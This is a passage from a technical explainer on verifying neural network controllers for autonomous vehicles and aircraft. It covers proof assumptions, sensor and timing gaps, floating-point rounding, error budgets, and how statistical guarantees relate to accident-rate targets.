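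Robustness training may still have helped. A closed-loop analysis showed that the robust network brings the drone to within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, but the ordinary network does not. The analysis covered only a small range of starting heights, with all other starting values fixed. Kessler and colleagues also caution that the robust network may simply have learned the task better.

### What a proof takes for granted

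The crosswind proof assumes that the car starts at rest on the centre line. A car that starts 2 metres off centre and drifts outwards at 2 metres per step is off the road before the controller can affect its position. The proof also assumes that the wind shifts by no more than 1 per step. These assumptions are easy to overlook once a verifier has reported success, because its query no longer includes them.

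The model can also be wrong about the sensor. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained controllers to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car around a corner using laser distance measurements. They used Verisig to check that in the model the car keeps at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. Of twelve controllers with 21 laser rays each, seven passed. Verisig ran out of time on four and crashed on the last. The team then drove all twelve on a real car, ten times each, in a corridor with the same dimensions:

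| Controllers | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, corridor unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

In the unchanged corridor, one of the verified controllers crashed in all ten runs and another in eight. Some surfaces reflected the laser away, so the sensor registered open space where there was a wall. The model did not include these false readings. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) also attributes the crashes to noisy sensor data.

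With the surfaces covered, the controllers without a proof did as well as those with one, so an inconclusive result did not indicate danger here. The difficulty of the proof was more informative. Among the controllers with a proof, the two that performed worst had needed smaller starting regions than the other five, which Ivanov and colleagues interpret as a sign of sensitivity to the input. When they simulated the corner with five rays missing, one of the two stayed safe in only 24 percent of runs.

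A verification result also assumes particular timing. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues showed with a taxiing aircraft that the result can depend heavily on the control rate. Delay can also invalidate a proof. Suppose the crosswind car has a perfect sensor and the exact reference law, but each command takes effect one step late. After a single wind shift of 1, the car's positions are 1, 2, 1, −3 and −7 metres, so it leaves the road at the fifth step even though the controller's error is zero. No error threshold can make up for this delay, so the designers would need a different law.

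### The program that runs on the machine

Most verifiers ignore rounding, which can make a result depend on the precision and order of the operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so one machine can produce several outputs for the same input.

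Studies of image classifiers have shown that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found small changes to images that altered the running network's classification, although a verifier had reported that no small change could do so. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but very differently in a particular computing environment. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the deployed networks' outputs.

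These networks and inputs came from a deliberate search, and ordinary rounding is much less dangerous. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such failures in three normally trained classifiers and found none among the test images with robustness certificates at the usual perturbation sizes. After Murray altered the networks to magnify their rounding errors, 0.25 to 7.9 percent of the certificates were false, although the networks were almost as accurate as before. Designers who use a network from an untrusted supplier therefore have more reason to worry about rounding than those who train their own.

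Murray addresses this by calculating a separate limit on the rounding error for every input in the region and requiring enough margin to cover it. This eliminated few certificates on all but one of the models.

The alternative is to verify the program code itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11 percent, wrong on 3 percent, and reached no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. Engineers can expose a false alarm by running the program on the reported input, but they have no comparable test for a false proof. Daggitt and colleagues are exploring certificates that would let a theorem prover check a verifier's proof independently.

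### Subtracting the gaps

If a gap between the model and the machine has a known limit, designers can subtract its effect from the threshold before they check the network. The 1.25 for the crosswind car already allows for wind and sensor error. Suppose the real car has four more imperfections:

- The steering changes the sideways velocity by up to a more or less than the command.
- Rounding changes the network's output by up to ρ.
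- The car's movement in each step differs from the model by up to m metres.
- Commands arrive late by up to a fraction τ of a step.

Repeating the derivation with these terms gives

$$|p_{k+2}| \le |r| + 1.75 + a + \rho + 2m + 22\tau$$

The movement error counts twice because the controller works out the car's drift from its last movement, which contains an error too. The factor of 22 arises because a command can be as large as 11 (9.75 from the law and 1.25 from the permitted errors), and lateness in both the current and the previous step matters. With illustrative values, the budget looks like this:

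| Gap | Limit | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rounding | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Movement error | 0.05 m per step | 0.10 |
| Lateness | 1 percent of a step | 0.22 |
| Total | | 0.43 |

The verifier should therefore check the network against 1.25 − 0.43 = 0.82. The network with a proved bound of 1.1 would fail, because its margin of 0.15 covers the steering and rounding errors but not the others. Faster electronics might be a better investment here than more training, because lateness accounts for half of the 0.43.

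The sum is pessimistic because it describes the case where every error reaches its limit at the same moment and in the same direction. It also works only for errors that have a limit. When a laser ray hits a reflective surface and does not return to the sensor, the measured distance can be wrong by the sensor's whole range. Engineers have to prevent such faults, detect them or estimate how often they occur.

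### Proofs, percentages and accident rates

Some guarantees allow exceptions, which must be rare enough to meet the safety objective. The reactor test of Hertneck and colleagues guarantees, with 99 percent confidence, that the error stays within the threshold for 99 percent of starting states. Pai's braking alert may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. A 99 percent guarantee for the alert could leave 1 operation in 100 uncovered, which is fifty times the target. Raising the confidence level would not help, because it reduces the risk of an unrepresentative sample without reducing the share of exceptions allowed.

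The reactor's measured results would not support the target either, because about 13 in 10,000 test runs exceeded the error threshold.

The same comparison works for other kinds of result:

| Result | Exceptions it allows | Does it support 2 in 10,000 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for every state in a region | none while the assumptions hold | yes, if the assumptions fail in at most 2 of 10,000 operations |
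| Error bound that holds in 95 percent of runs, as in the study by Waite and colleagues | 1 run in 20 | no, by a factor of 250 |
| Collision probability of at most 0.0605 per encounter, from Katz and colleagues | about 6 encounters in 100 | only if at most 1 operation in 300 includes such an encounter |
| 1.5 million random simulations without a failure | about 2 in a million, at 95 percent confidence | yes, if the simulations resemble real use |

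The first row shows that we still need statistics after a proof. Suppose the crosswind car takes 1,000 steps per trip and its sensor error exceeds 0.25 metres with probability q at each step. The probability that this happens at least once in a trip is at most 1,000q, even if the errors are correlated. For this bound to meet a target of 2 in 10,000 trips, q must be at most 2 in 10 million. We still have to test whether the sensor meets that limit, but this may be easier than testing the whole car.

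A system can also have counterexamples and still meet a target for its accident rate. About one in 21 million of Bak and Tran's random encounters with converging altitudes ended in a collision. That rate is far below 2 in 10,000, but the system still fails a requirement never to collide. The low rate also depends on their sampling, which drew speeds and directions uniformly from the whole operating range. An aircraft whose usual route produces one of the failing encounters could face it on every flight.
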